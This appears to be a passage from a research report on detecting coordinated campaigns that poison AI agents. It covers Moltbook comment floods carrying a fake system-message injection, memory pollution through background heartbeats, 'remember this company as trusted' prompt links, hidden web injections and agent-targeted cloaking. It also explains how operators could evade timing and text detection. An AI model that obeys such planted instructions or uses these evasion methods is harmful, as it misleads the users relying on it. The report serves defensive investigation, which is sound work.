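The clearest case of synchronized posting on Moltbook is in *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026), a study of 55,932 agents over the forum's first fourteen days. Four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, 32.4% of all comments in the first part of the study. Almost all of their comments with a readable date were posted on one day, February 5.

On 877 posts, at least two of the four had commented. The median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, and 75.6% of the gaps were shorter than a minute. A ten-second window would have missed more than half of these matches.

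A 12-second gap between comments is not conclusive on its own, because the four accounts looked for new posts with few upvotes, which brings their comments close together anyway. They commented about 12 minutes after publication on average, compared with 2.4 hours for other commenters. A fair baseline should include this habit. If two accounts arrive independently with random delays averaging 12 minutes, the median gap between them is 12 × ln 2, or about eight minutes, and only 8% of gaps are under a minute. The observed gaps are far shorter. The comparison is rough, because a few very late comments could raise the average well above the typical delay.

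A text-similarity test would have missed these accounts. Li measured how similar in meaning each account's comments were to one another. The four accounts averaged 0.157, compared with 0.258 for a sample of ordinary commenters, so their comments were more varied than normal. Comments by different members of the group were about as dissimilar, at 0.160. Li suggests that the operator used many different prompts to generate them. An operator can easily vary wording with a language model, but has to slow the accounts down or give them separate schedules to vary their timing.

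Timing doesn't prove who ran the accounts. Li first attributes them to one person but, after the text analysis, allows for several operators. Independent scripts that watch the same feed of new posts could also comment within seconds of each other. It is harder to explain why four independent scripts would do nearly all their work on the same day and then stop. The accounts' share of comments fell from 32.1% to 0.5% afterwards. There may have been other such groups that nobody can trace, since 39% of the comments Li collected had no author name.

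### Regular posting as a sign of autonomy

Li's main aim was different: to separate agents that act on their own from agents whose owners tell them what to post. The measure is the coefficient of variation (CoV) of the intervals between an account's posts, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean:

CoV = σ / μ

Here μ is the mean interval, not the signal strength in the earlier formula. An agent that posts exactly every four hours has a CoV of 0. If the intervals are one, one, one and 13 hours, the mean is still four hours, but the standard deviation is 5.2 hours and the CoV is 1.3. Posts at completely random times have a CoV of about 1.

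Li classifies accounts that score below 0.5 as autonomous, on the theory that they follow their heartbeat, and those above 1.0 as human-influenced, because people prompt agents at irregular times. Only 9,838 accounts had the five posts needed to calculate a score. Li classified 15.3% of these as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced, with the rest in between. Li then traced six themes that had made Moltbook famous, including a crustacean religion and claims of machine consciousness, and found that none began with a clearly autonomous account.

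The evidence for this reading of the CoV is thin. In a February 7 draft, Li wrote that the timing signal agreed with independent signs in the content and in the owners' profiles. But in the February 12 version, which used more data, neither was significantly associated with timing. The main remaining support comes from an outage. Moltbook went offline after security researchers found its database open to anyone, and when it returned, every agent needed a new login.

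Li gives two conflicting accounts of which agents returned first after the outage. In one, human-influenced agents did, because 87.7% of the agents that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% of agents overall (Li gives the overall figure as 54.8% elsewhere). In the other, heartbeat-driven agents returned first because they needed no manual setup, and the autonomous share rose from 9.2% before the outage to 47.9% in the three days after the restart. The percentages could both be correct because they cover different periods, but the explanations contradict each other. If every agent needed a new login, none could return until its owner acted, so the order of return mainly reflects which owners were paying attention.

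The outage may also have distorted the CoV itself. Li gives its length as 44 hours and describes removing intervals shorter than one second, but does not mention removing this one. Take an agent that posts exactly every four hours and has one 44-hour gap. If it was active on both sides of the outage, its CoV comes out between about 1.0 and 1.5, depending on how long it was on the forum. A perfectly regular agent would therefore count as human-influenced. (The methods section dates the start of the outage to January 31, which would make it 68 hours long and the distortion worse. The introduction also gives February 1, which fits the 44 hours.)

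Even a sound version of the measure would not help much against seeding. A campaign's operator can tell an agent to praise a supplier at every heartbeat, and the account will look autonomous. Li acknowledges that operators could imitate a heartbeat by scheduling their prompts, but thinks this would limit their flexibility. A paid campaign with a fixed message hardly needs flexibility. The CoV also describes only one account, so it cannot show that two accounts are working together. It is probably most useful for building the baseline, since the null model has to preserve the schedules of accounts with a low CoV.

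### Floods

Some campaigns post so fast that counting posts per minute is enough to detect them. In *When Agents Talk*, 10a Labs (2026) classified 18.28% of 228,684 Moltbook posts as toxic, manipulative or malicious. These included two floods of posts on January 31, both from a pair of accounts, Hackerclaw and thehackerman.

One flood of posts repeated a slogan offering "karma for karma", where karma is the forum's measure of reputation. It began with a single post at 04:24 UTC, apparently a test. At 15:49, 199 posts appeared within a minute, and at 16:06, 4,999 did. Moltbook was receiving nearly 43,000 posts a day at the time, according to Li, so that minute held almost three hours of normal traffic. An agent that checked the forum shortly afterwards, sorted by newest, would have seen little else.

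The other flood started 27 minutes later with 1,019 posts in two minutes and continued in smaller bursts until 20:08, for a total of 1,884. Its posts opened with a friendly greeting and contained a prompt injection that imitated a hidden system message and included fake commands to upvote and follow. It is unknown whether the injection worked, because 10a Labs documented what agents could have read but did not measure whether any agent's behavior or memory changed.

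Detecting these floods didn't require sophisticated methods, and they came before Moltbook made agents solve a test before posting. They differ from the four commenting accounts in almost every way that matters to an investigator. The floods repeated their text and came from two accounts with similar names, so text matching would have caught them as easily as timing analysis.

### Bursts of attention

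*MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026) provides data for studying less obvious coordination. The dataset covers 11,874 Moltbook agents over 30 days and records who posted, commented and upvoted, and when. Unlike most datasets on coordination, it also shows which posts agents were likely to see, through 31 snapshots of the forum's feeds taken roughly twice a day.

One study defines a coordination episode as at least five agents acting on the same post within ten minutes, and links agents that take part in the same episodes. It found 5,479 episodes on posts, each involving about nine agents and lasting four minutes on average. Compared with similar posts from the same community and period, posts with an episode had 506% more early engagement and appeared in the snapshots 243% more often.

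The forum's own staff account for some of these increases. The founder's X account was linked to 2,328 agents, many of which he had created for maintenance and testing. Excluding accounts known to belong to the platform reduced the increases to 365% and 105%. The engagement figure is also partly circular, since a post qualifies only if at least five agents engage with it, a condition its comparison posts don't have to meet. The increase in visibility is more informative, though popular posts attract bursts of comments and good positions in the feed without any coordination.

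The larger problem is that the rule has no baseline for how often agents' schedules overlap by chance. If 1,000 unrelated agents each wake every four hours at scattered times, about 42 of them wake in any ten-minute period. If just five of those comment on the same popular post, that counts as an episode. Mukherjee and colleagues labeled suspicious activity by combining bursts with the forum's spam flags, but they describe these labels as weak and did not have anyone check them. A detector trained on them could learn to recognize whatever Moltbook already marks as spam.

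The dataset could still support a better test, because it has the timestamps that a schedule-aware baseline requires. One time window won't suit a whole platform, because reply times differ widely between communities. The median reply took about seven minutes in the announcements community, 52 minutes in the general one and 20 hours in the cryptocurrency one. Five agents replying within ten minutes would therefore be odd under a cryptocurrency post but not under an announcement.

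### Slow seeding

Campaigns on social platforms have a reason to post in bursts, because a burst can push a topic into the trending list or a post to the top of a feed. *Temporal Nuances of Coordination Network Semantics* (2021) notes that regular but widely spaced coordination is less useful for amplification, which relies on many accounts acting at once.

An operator who wants a claim in agents' memories gains much less from publishing posts simultaneously. Suppose a new post stays near the top of a forum for an hour, and agents wake every four hours at scattered times. Six posts published together reach a quarter of the agents, while publishing them 40 minutes apart reaches all of them, although each agent sees only one or two. On the open web, where articles stay searchable for months, the operator has even less need to publish them close together.

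In *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show that posts an agent merely comes across can poison its memory. They built a closed copy of Moltbook and let OpenClaw agents browse it during their background heartbeats. In the January 2026 version they tested, the heartbeat ran in the same session as the user's conversation, so whatever the agent read stayed in its working context. The planted posts contained false claims but no prompt injection. Depending on the setup, agents saved the false content to long-term memory in up to 91% of cases, and it influenced up to 76% of answers in later sessions.

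Apparent consensus had the strongest influence on the agents' immediate answers, misleading them in up to 61% of cases. A campaign therefore has a reason to make several accounts agree, but they don't have to do so at the same time. To an agent that reads a thread on day 15, six approving comments look just as unanimous whether they were posted over two weeks or within a minute.

Longer windows catch some slow campaigns that shorter ones miss. The longest window that Panayiotou and colleagues tested was one day, whereas the synchrony test that Tang and colleagues ran on the Chinese GEO accounts measures time in weeks. If two accounts each publish in three different weeks out of 26, the probability that they share all three weeks by chance is one in 2,600. Such a match justifies a closer look at a single pair, but among thousands of pairs some will match by accident. An operator can remove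 even this trace by giving every account its own random delay, which only makes some of the articles appear later. Accounts that show no synchrony may therefore still belong to one campaign, and an investigator who suspects this has to compare what the accounts published.

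## Measuring shared text and shared claims

An operator can spread a campaign's articles over months, but every article still has to contain the message the client paid for. Investigators therefore also compare what accounts and sites wrote, and can look for shared wording, meaning or factual claims.

### One pair of reviews at three levels

Suppose two sites publish reviews of Torvik, a fictional packaging supplier. One review reads, "Torvik ships within two days, and its boxes hold 40 kilos." The other reads, "I ordered on Monday and had my Torvik cartons by Wednesday. They take 40 kg without buckling." Torvik's data sheet gives a limit of 25 kg.

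To compare wording, an investigator can split each text into character n-grams, which are overlapping runs of n characters. With n = 5, the name "Torvik" contains "torvi" and "orvik". Ignoring capitals and punctuation, the first review has 52 different five-character runs and the second has 87. They share six of the 133 different runs found across both reviews, so their Jaccard similarity is 6/133, or about 0.05. If the second site had copied the first review and changed only "boxes" to "cartons", the score would be 0.71.

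N-grams catch copied text even after small edits or typing errors, and they work in languages such as Chinese that don't put spaces between words. They also take little computation, because hashing can find the likely matches among ten thousand pages without comparing all of the roughly 50 million pairs.

The investigator compares meaning using embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes for a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The two Torvik reviews would probably have a high cosine similarity. Computing embeddings takes one model run per page, which is practical for most investigations. But honest reviews of two different suppliers may also score fairly high, since both discuss boxes and delivery. Even a claim and its opposite can have similar embeddings, because phrases like "hold 40 kilos" and "do not hold 40 kilos" share a topic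 and most of their words.

At the level of claims, the investigator reduces each page to statements with a subject, a property and a value. Both reviews then yield exactly the same claims, that Torvik delivers in two days and that its boxes hold 40 kg, although the texts share almost no wording. This level also takes the most work, because a person or a language model has to read every page, convert units and work out that Monday to Wednesday is two days, and can make a mistake at each step. Vague praise such as "great service" yields no claims to compare.

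Investigators should set the similarity threshold using pairs of texts that are probably unrelated, such as reviews of other packaging suppliers by long-established trade magazines. If only one such pair in 1,000 has an embedding similarity above 0.9, 0.9 is a reasonable starting point for that embedding model and subject. Other models and shorter texts may need a different threshold. Investigators should then read a sample of pairs on both sides of the threshold. Claims need a different kind of threshold, based on how many claims two pages share and how rare those claims are. The weighting used for rare brands also works for claims, so a load limit that only four pages mention counts for far more than a delivery time that hundreds mention.

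### Rewording by language models

Copying used to be the easiest way to fill many accounts with one message. Scala argues in *Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation* (2026) that this has changed. Generative AI can easily produce many versions of a message with the same meaning but different wording, which weakens detection based on exact duplicates. The paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how much detection weakens. One pair of the Torvik reviews gives a rough idea of the drop, with an n-gram score of 0.71 after a one-word edit and 0.05 after a full rewrite. An investigator could measure the drop properly by having a language model reword the articles of a known campaign, then counting how many pairs still exceed each threshold.

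Embeddings should recover many reworded pairs, but looser matching also flags more innocent pairs. For example, the TikTok videos that Luceri and colleagues matched by their speech mostly reused the same clips. Embeddings also fail when an operator varies the subject as well as the wording, as the four Moltbook commenters did.

A commercial campaign can't vary its content that freely. If its purpose is to make agents believe that Torvik's boxes hold 40 kg, most of its pages have to include that claim. Evading claim matching would therefore undermine the campaign more than evading matching at any other level. Claim matching can still fail if the campaign gives each site a different selling point, or makes only claims that honest reviewers also make.

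### Why shared errors are better evidence than shared facts

Two reviews may both say that Torvik is based in Rotterdam simply because it is. It is harder to explain why both give the same wrong load limit. Researchers in data integration, which combines databases that may disagree, turned this idea into a method for detecting copying. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, start with three quantities:

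- ε is the probability that a source gets a fact wrong when it works independently.
- n is the number of possible false values, all assumed equally likely.
- c is the probability that a copier copies any particular value instead of finding it independently.

Two independent sources give the same true value with probability (1 − ε)². They give the same false value with probability ε²/n, because both have to be wrong and then pick the same one of n mistakes. If one source copies from the other, these probabilities become

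P(same true value) = c(1 − ε) + (1 − c)(1 − ε)²

P(same false value) = cε + (1 − c)ε²/n

With an error rate of 0.1, 50 possible false values and a copying probability of 0.8, the numbers are as follows.

| What the two sources say about one fact | Probability if independent | Probability if one copies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same true value | 0.81 | 0.882 | 1.09 |
| Same false value | 0.0002 | 0.08004 | 400 |
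| Different values | 0.1898 | 0.03796 | 0.2 |

Two sources are about 400 times more likely to share a false value if one copies the other, while a shared true value is hardly evidence of copying. A disagreement makes copying five times less likely.

The investigator multiplies the ratios for all the facts that both sources cover. Suppose two sites each give values for the same ten facts about Torvik, and the investigator starts with a 1% probability of copying. If the sites agree on nine true values and disagree on the tenth, the probability of copying falls to about 0.4%. If one of the nine shared values is false, it rises to about 62%, and if two are false, to 99.8%.

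Dong and colleagues count two sources as dependent if they take the same data from a common source, even if neither copied from the other, and say that their formula still gives a high probability of dependence in that case. This matters for paid campaigns, whose writers may never see each other's articles but all work from the client's brief.

The figure of 400 depends heavily on the assumptions. *Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015) gives an example about American state capitals in which two sources are right only 20% of the time. A false value they share scores 3.89 on a logarithmic scale, so it is about 49 times more likely under copying. Careless sources make so many mistakes that some will coincide by chance. Popular mistakes also weaken the evidence. If half of all wrong answers about Torvik's load limit are 40 kg, perhaps because a well-known retailer once misprinted it, two sites that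 both list 40 kg are only about 16 times more likely to be dependent.

The investigator also needs to know which values are false. Dong and colleagues estimate this from the data, alternating between judging which values are true and judging which sources copy. A later version, *Data Fusion* (2015), warns that the calculation has to consider copying from the start. Otherwise a source with many duplicates can win the first vote, and the errors it shares with them are then treated as true. Campaigns about obscure products create much the same problem. If most pages about Torvik belong to the campaign, the calculation has few other pages to compare them with, so the investigator should check the claims against data sheets, registries or the product itself.

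*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) points out another weakness, that shared mistakes don't help detect copying from a good source. A careful campaign can publish only accurate facts along with its praise, and opinions such as "the best supplier for small firms" have no true value to check. In such cases, the investigator can look for rare details instead, since six sites are also unlikely to share a true but obscure detail by coincidence when no other site mentions it.

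### Five pages and one witness

Copy detection can also keep an agent from counting copied pages as independent evidence. Suppose each source is right 65% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and an agent starts out undecided. One source in favor should raise the agent's confidence to 65%, and five independent sources in favor should raise it to 96%. If all five pages repeat one marketing brief, they count as one source, so the agent's confidence should be 65%, not 96%.

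In *Data Fusion*, Dong and colleagues give each additional source a vote equal to the probability that it provided its value independently of the sources already counted. If the investigator is certain that five pages depend on one another, and c, the probability that a dependent page copied its value, is 0.8, their votes are 1, 0.2, 0.04, 0.008 and 0.0016, so together they count as about 1.25 sources.

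The researchers tested this on author lists for computer science books, collected from 877 online bookstores. A simple majority vote gave the correct authors for 71 of 100 books. Discounting copied listings raised this to 83, and also considering each store's accuracy and the similarity between lists raised it to 89. Ten bookstores appeared to have more than ten copiers each. A vote among those ten alone was right for only 58 books, so being widely copied did not indicate accuracy.

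AI agents often fail to make such a correction. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) examined 256 answers by Yuanbao, a search assistant from the Chinese company Tencent. In 33.2% of them, Yuanbao cited several pages that traced back to the same original source. All 256 answers had passed a check for correctness, so the duplicated evidence did no visible harm, but it means that users can't treat the number of citations as a measure of support.

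Repetition can also outweigh a source's credibility. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 openly available language models conflicting information about fictional people, places and products. The models generally preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media users, but repeating the less credible source's version could reverse the preference. A campaign with many accounts but no reputable ones could exploit this. Additional training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences.

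A false claim can look corroborated without many pages repeating it. Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, planted pages about invented brands in a closed copy of part of the web, then asked ten agents for product recommendations. They kept the number of planted pages constant but made the evidence look stronger, from bare assertions to ratings, certifications and test reports. They tested each agent with an ordinary prompt and with one that urged caution. With the cautious prompt, agents that saw a planted page recommended the fake brand in 28.6% of cases with bare assertions and 38.6% with apparent corroboration. The agents looked up independent evidence about 17% of the time in both cases, so the difference didn't come from less checking. With the ordinary prompt, they looked up independent evidence only about 2% of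 the time and recommended the fake brands more often.

Asking several agents for a second opinion may not help if they all read the same material. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents that shared one feed accepted rumors more than half the time, whether they decided by majority vote or another model judged the case with access to the original material. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that three agents that share an underlying model, document collection or tool may provide much less independent information than three separate messages suggest.

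### Counting each source once

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to count each source only once. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, tested this instruction on 2,976 artificial problems. In each, two sources each gave three reports on a yes-or-no question, and each report had a 65% chance of being right. The prompt explained how strongly a source's reports depended on one another, so the researchers could calculate the correct answer exactly. Three agreeing reports from one source carried as much evidence as three independent reports when their errors were unrelated, 1.70 at a correlation of 0.3, 1.27 at 0.6, and one when the reports were copies.

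The effect of the instruction depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighed the reports almost perfectly without it. When they followed it on reports that shared a source but had unrelated errors, they discarded good evidence, and their answers were typically off by about 21 percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5 normally gave agreeing reports too much weight. The instruction made its answers worse when the errors were unrelated and better, by about the same amount, when the reports were copies. Operators of search agents should therefore test such an instruction on their model before adopting it.

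The instruction also told models to use each source's earliest report. On the web, that could favor a campaign that publishes first. If software mistakenly groups an honest reviewer with six campaign sites and keeps only the oldest page, it may discard the honest review. Keeping each group's majority view instead had less than half the error when the reports were independent, but the six campaign sites would still outvote the honest reviewer.

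*Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) found that models able to identify reports of the same clinical trial didn't reliably use that connection when they weighed the evidence. It tested identifying the reports and combining the evidence as separate tasks. A model made an error if it marked a second report of a trial as independent confirmation.

Training may work better than instructions. Zhao and colleagues built a small model that checks an answer in steps. One step checks whether the cited pages come from at least two independent origins. The model's overall grades were exactly right for 83.9% of test cases, and it generated about 2,100 tokens (word fragments) per answer. They then used its grades to train another model to write better-supported answers. On 512 questions, the average grade rose from 2.83 to 4.19 on a scale of 1 to 7.

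Most of that improvement came from steps other than source independence. The published grades imply that 43% of the answers that reached the independence check failed it before training and 35% failed it afterwards. The trained model could only rewrite answers from pages it already had. If those pages all had one origin, it could avoid overstating the support but could not find an independent source.

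An agent can also remove duplicates when it retrieves notes from memory. *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that repeatedly retrieve a stored claim, rephrase it and save it again, until one source occupies several places in the search results. The system groups notes by origin and passes on only one from each group. It also removes notes that a verified correction has replaced, and checks the final answer against authoritative evidence. On 190 questions across four memory systems, accuracy rose from 82.5% to 92.0% with one language model and from 78.2% to 91.6% with another. These results combine all three steps, so grouping alone may account for only part of the gain.

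This grouping depends on records of where each note came from. An agent using it would count three summaries of one Torvik review as a single source. It would probably count six reviews from six campaign sites as six sources, because each site has its own address and none of the notes is derived from another. To merge them, the agent would need other evidence that the sites are connected, such as shared errors, rare claims or technical traces.

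### Innocent reasons for similar content

Copy detection can establish that ten pages have one origin, and an agent should then discount them whether or not anyone intended to deceive it. Pages can share an origin without being part of a campaign, so accusing someone of running one requires further evidence.

| Innocent cause | What the pages share | Evidence that separates it from a campaign |
|---|---|---|
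| News syndication | Whole articles | The pages credit a news agency, and the sites carry its stories on many other subjects |
| Press release | Figures, phrases and sometimes errors | The company published the release openly at an earlier date, and the pages present it as company news |
| Quotation | One passage | The pages name the speaker, and the match disappears once the investigator removes the quoted passage |
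| Common template | Headings, order and stock phrases | The same template appears on pages about unrelated brands by unrelated authors |
| Same language model | Style, structure and common mistakes | The model produces the same features in response to a neutral question that doesn't mention the client's message |

Press releases are the hardest of these to separate from a campaign, since a company may issue one and also pay for articles based on it. The 40 kg error might have started in Torvik's announcement, which ten trade reporters then repeated. In that case, the reporters were careless but not part of a hidden operation. The ten pages would be more suspicious if they claimed to describe their writers' own tests, because independent tests would be unlikely to reproduce the company's mistake. "I ordered on Monday" is also a first-hand claim, and an investigator could ask the reviewer for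 a receipt or a photo.

A shared template neither proves nor rules out coordination. Website software supplies the same headings to thousands of honest businesses, and a shared plugin can put nearly identical prompts for AI assistants on unrelated sites. But paid writers use templates too, as the titles in the Chinese GEO network show. Investigators should compare the text that fills the template, since two pages titled "Top five packaging suppliers" are only suspicious if they recommend the same obscure companies.

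A newer problem is that two honest authors who ask language models similar questions may publish the same mistake. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues. When two of the models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 2% implied by the 50 equally likely mistakes in the earlier example. With 60% in the formula, a shared false value is about 13 times likelier under copying, down from 400. If the two models also always failed on the same questions, the ratio would be only about 1.5, and a shared error would be almost worthless as evidence of copying.

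Investigators can check for this by asking several popular models about Torvik's load limit with web search turned off, because a model that can search may find the campaign's own pages and repeat their claim. If most of the models return 40 kg, the two reviewers may have trusted the same kind of tool. If the models can't identify the company or return different figures, a shared model is a much less likely explanation.

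## Searching for instructions and pages meant only for agents

A campaign aimed at agents can leave signs that have no close equivalent on social platforms. Its pages may contain instructions about what an assistant should remember, include text that human visitors can't see, or show different content to agents than to browsers. These signs are evidence that someone tried to influence agents, but not that several sites were coordinated.

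### Links that ask an assistant to remember a company

Most major AI assistants accept prefilled links, which are web addresses with a prompt attached. Clicking one opens the assistant with the prompt already in the input box, and the assistant may run it immediately. A blog can use such a link honestly, in a "Summarize with AI" button that requests a summary of the article. The buttons that Microsoft reported in February 2026 added a request to remember the company behind the site as a trusted source. A visitor who clicks gets the summary and may never notice the added request. The assistant also has less reason to distrust this request than an instruction on a web page, because it arrives in the user's own input box.

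Microsoft's researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic for 60 days. They found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services. All 31 were real businesses, and one sold security products. In some prompts, the company asked the assistant to trust it on a particular subject, such as cryptocurrency. The most aggressive prompts also included marketing copy that listed product features.

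These figures count attempts. Microsoft did not report how many people clicked, how many assistants stored the request or how long any stored memory lasted. It says that results varied by assistant and over time, and that several tricks no longer worked on its own assistant, Copilot. The sample also covers only links in emails, so it doesn't measure how many websites have such buttons.

### What the keyword search finds

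Microsoft published its search as a set of queries that security teams can run on their own emails, chat messages and click records. Each query selects links to well-known assistants, decodes the attached prompts and reports any that contain at least one of seven words: "remember", "memory", "trusted", "authoritative", "future", "citation" or "cite".

Because one word is enough for a match, the queries also return harmless links. A university library's button might ask for a summary and tell the assistant to "cite" page numbers, a car magazine's might ask what an article predicts about the "future" of batteries, and a language school's might ask how to "remember" irregular verbs. Microsoft doesn't say how many harmless links its queries return, so a match is only a reason to read the prompt.

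A stricter rule could match only prompts that both ask the assistant to store something and name the company or website to store. It would exclude all three harmless buttons and still match every sample prompt that Microsoft printed. Neither rule would catch a prompt in another language, a phrase like "keep in mind", or a shortened link that hides the assistant's address. The query for click records comes closest to measuring an effect because it lists the users who followed a suspicious link, but it can't show what their assistants stored.

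### One tool, many companies

Microsoft traced the 31 companies' similar prompts to public tools. A free software package called CiteMET and website plugins supply ready-made code for the buttons, so unconnected companies can publish nearly identical prompts. A text-similarity test would probably link many of these companies, and the resulting network could be mistaken for one large campaign.

The similarity is therefore evidence of a shared technique, not of one campaign. Looking at who benefits is more useful. In Microsoft's examples, each company's link promotes that company, which requires no cooperation. But if six supposedly independent review sites had buttons telling assistants to remember Torvik, the fictional packaging supplier, a shared plugin would explain the wording but not why they all chose Torvik. As with other templates, investigators should link sites by the names inserted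 into the standard wording.

### Scanning the web for hidden instructions

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of prompt injections. The search returned 27,860 matches, and the researchers confirmed 12,075 of them as injections. Many of the others were tutorials, code examples or news articles that quoted an injection. The confirmed cases were on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million.

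Two search engines for internet-connected servers turned up more cases, for a total of 15,387. Some cases count toward more than one row of this table.

| What the text tells an AI system to do | Cases | Hosts (site addresses) |
|---|---|---|
| Produce nonsense or otherwise malfunction | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Leave personal or copyrighted material alone | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal that it is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
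| Abandon its task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote or trust a product, person or source | 1,521 | 139 |
| Disclose confidential information | 13 | 10 |

Most of these site owners seem to want AI systems to go away or fail. Promotion, the purpose closest to the Microsoft cases, accounted for about 10% of the total. Instructions from outsiders were also rare. In the Common Crawl data, the site's own operator was responsible for 81% of cases, while comments and forum posts made up less than 2%. Common Crawl misses most social media, however, so the real share from outsiders may be higher.

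Reuse was common here too, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of cases. Khodayari and colleagues write that their data "does not show coordination", and page counts alone can mislead. One template, which declares a page the authoritative source on its subject, appeared on 540 pages of a single host, probably because one owner pasted the same text everywhere. Another appeared on 1,018 hosts, about once on each. One operator with many servers could have produced this pattern, or many administrators could have copied the same configuration file. An investigator would have to check who runs the servers.

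About 87% of the instructions were invisible to human visitors. Roughly half were in HTTP headers, which a server sends before the page itself. Others were in code comments, metadata, or page text that was tiny, matched the background color or sat behind another element. An investigator can find text hidden on a page by loading the page in an automated browser and checking the size, position and contrast of each passage. Hidden text alone proves little, since ordinary pages contain closed menus and labels for screen readers, but it becomes suspicious when it contains instructions for an AI system.

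Investigators should save the original page and its headers, because many agents convert pages to plain text, which erases the evidence that a passage was hidden. This conversion also seems to make injections more effective. When Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarize pages containing planted instructions, the models followed them in 3.9% of trials with plain text and 1.1% with full HTML. The researchers did not test whether anything entered an agent's memory.

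*AI threats in the wild* (2026) describes a similar scan of Common Crawl by Google. Most of the first matches were also harmless texts about prompt injection. Google then used its Gemini model to judge whether each suspicious passage fitted the rest of the page, and people reviewed the results. Cases classed as malicious rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no absolute numbers, so the increase could be a few pages or thousands.

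### Better evidence of a common operator

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026), by the security company Zscaler, describes a group of sites connected by one account on GitHub, where developers publish code. This is a much stronger connection than similar wording. One site posed as documentation for a software package and used hidden text and metadata to tell coding agents that they had to buy a $3 license to fix an error. The GitHub account that hosted the package had ten such projects, each linked to a different site with similar hidden instructions. Judging by their addresses, the sites posed as a running blog, a restaurant booking service and a travel authority, among other things.

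Anyone can install CiteMET, but only people with access to that GitHub account could add projects to the account, so the projects probably have a common operator, even if this doesn't identify the person. Payment details can help in the same way as advertising codes. The fake documentation site included a cryptocurrency wallet address, which investigators could look for on other sites.

Zscaler also found a site that imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and used hidden text to present itself as the official site. Both cases used hidden text and the same metadata format, but Zscaler reported no GitHub link for the DeBank imitation and treated the two as separate campaigns.

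In Zscaler's own tests, four of 26 models paid for the fake license. Two accepted the DeBank imitation as genuine, each in a different test setup, but none did when they also had the real site for comparison.

### Comparing what a browser and an agent receive

Common Crawl stores the version of a page that its own crawler received, which may differ from the version an agent receives. Agents usually identify themselves by name in each request, such as ChatGPT-User for pages that ChatGPT fetches on a user's behalf. A site can recognize the name and send a different page. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, call this agent-targeted cloaking. The user normally sees only the agent's answer, so they have no reason to suspect that the agent received a different page.

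Requesting a page once as a browser and once as an agent, then comparing the two copies, can reveal cloaking, where a site serves agents different content. But the comparison also picks up headlines, advertisements and timestamps that change between any two visits. Such ordinary changes explain most of the apparent cloaking in the data of Chen and colleagues. A simple comparison flagged 7.2% of sites when both requests came from a browser, and between 7.7% and 8.9% when one of them declared an AI name.

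Their method measures this ordinary change first. It requests each page as the Chrome browser at the start and end of a series. In between, it sends requests under 15 other identities and one more as Chrome, in random order and at least two seconds apart. All the requests use the same software and connection, and almost all differ only in the declared name. The difference δ between two copies is 1 minus the Jaccard similarity of their five-word runs. The difference that the site makes for an agent is then

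Δ = min(δ(r₁, a), δ(r₂, a)) − δ(r₁, r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the first and last browser copies and a is the agent's copy. Suppose the two browser copies of a news page differ by 0.10 because the headlines have changed. If the agent's copy differs from the closer one by 0.12, Δ is only 0.02. If it differs by 0.45, Δ is 0.35, well above the threshold of 0.05 in the main test. A second measure counts added text, which Δ can miss when a long page gains only a sentence or two.

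Chen and colleagues used the extra Chrome request as a control, setting their thresholds so that no more than 1% of sites would appear to alter the page for it. With these thresholds, the method still found 97% of the changes they had planted on test pages.

In October 2026, the researchers tested 4,705 popular sites. Requests sent as ChatGPT-User received the same page as a browser on 74% of them, a refusal on 21% and an altered page on 5%. Much of that 5% was unrelated to AI, since a made-up research bot also received altered pages on 2.9% of sites. The researchers read the suspicious passages themselves and found only four sites that sent agents text addressed to AI systems and withheld it from browsers.

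None of the four sites looks like a case of covert seeding. Two sent agents documentation for coding agents, one added an introduction for AI readers, and one, a news publisher, sent agents a bank's advertisement. Of 77 sites whose pages matched a list of typical agent-directed phrases, 76 showed the same text to browsers. On popular sites, comparing the copies sent to agents and browsers may therefore add little to a phrase search. This may not apply to new domains set up for a campaign, which are unlikely to appear in a list of popular sites.

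### The advertisement and other ordinary explanations

The description of the publisher matches *Time* magazine. According to Digiday's *Time has started serving ads to AI agents* (2026), the magazine sends agents text-only copies of its articles and sells advertising in them, with a label that names the sponsor. In *How Time Serves Ads to AI Agents*, Lane (2026) found that the advertisement made up 41% to 70% of each page that had one and came before most of the article. An openly labeled advertisement is not inauthentic, but the label appears only at the top, and many retrieval systems split pages into pieces. An agent could therefore receive the sponsor's claims without the label and store them with *Time* as the apparent source.

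Most differences between the pages sent to agents and to people have simpler causes than poisoning. Many sites build their pages with scripts that agents often don't run, so they send agents a finished copy, a practice called prerendering. Others offer a version in Markdown, a plain text format that is easier for models to read. Most refusals come from bot management services, such as those from Cloudflare and Akamai, which block automated visitors for many sites.

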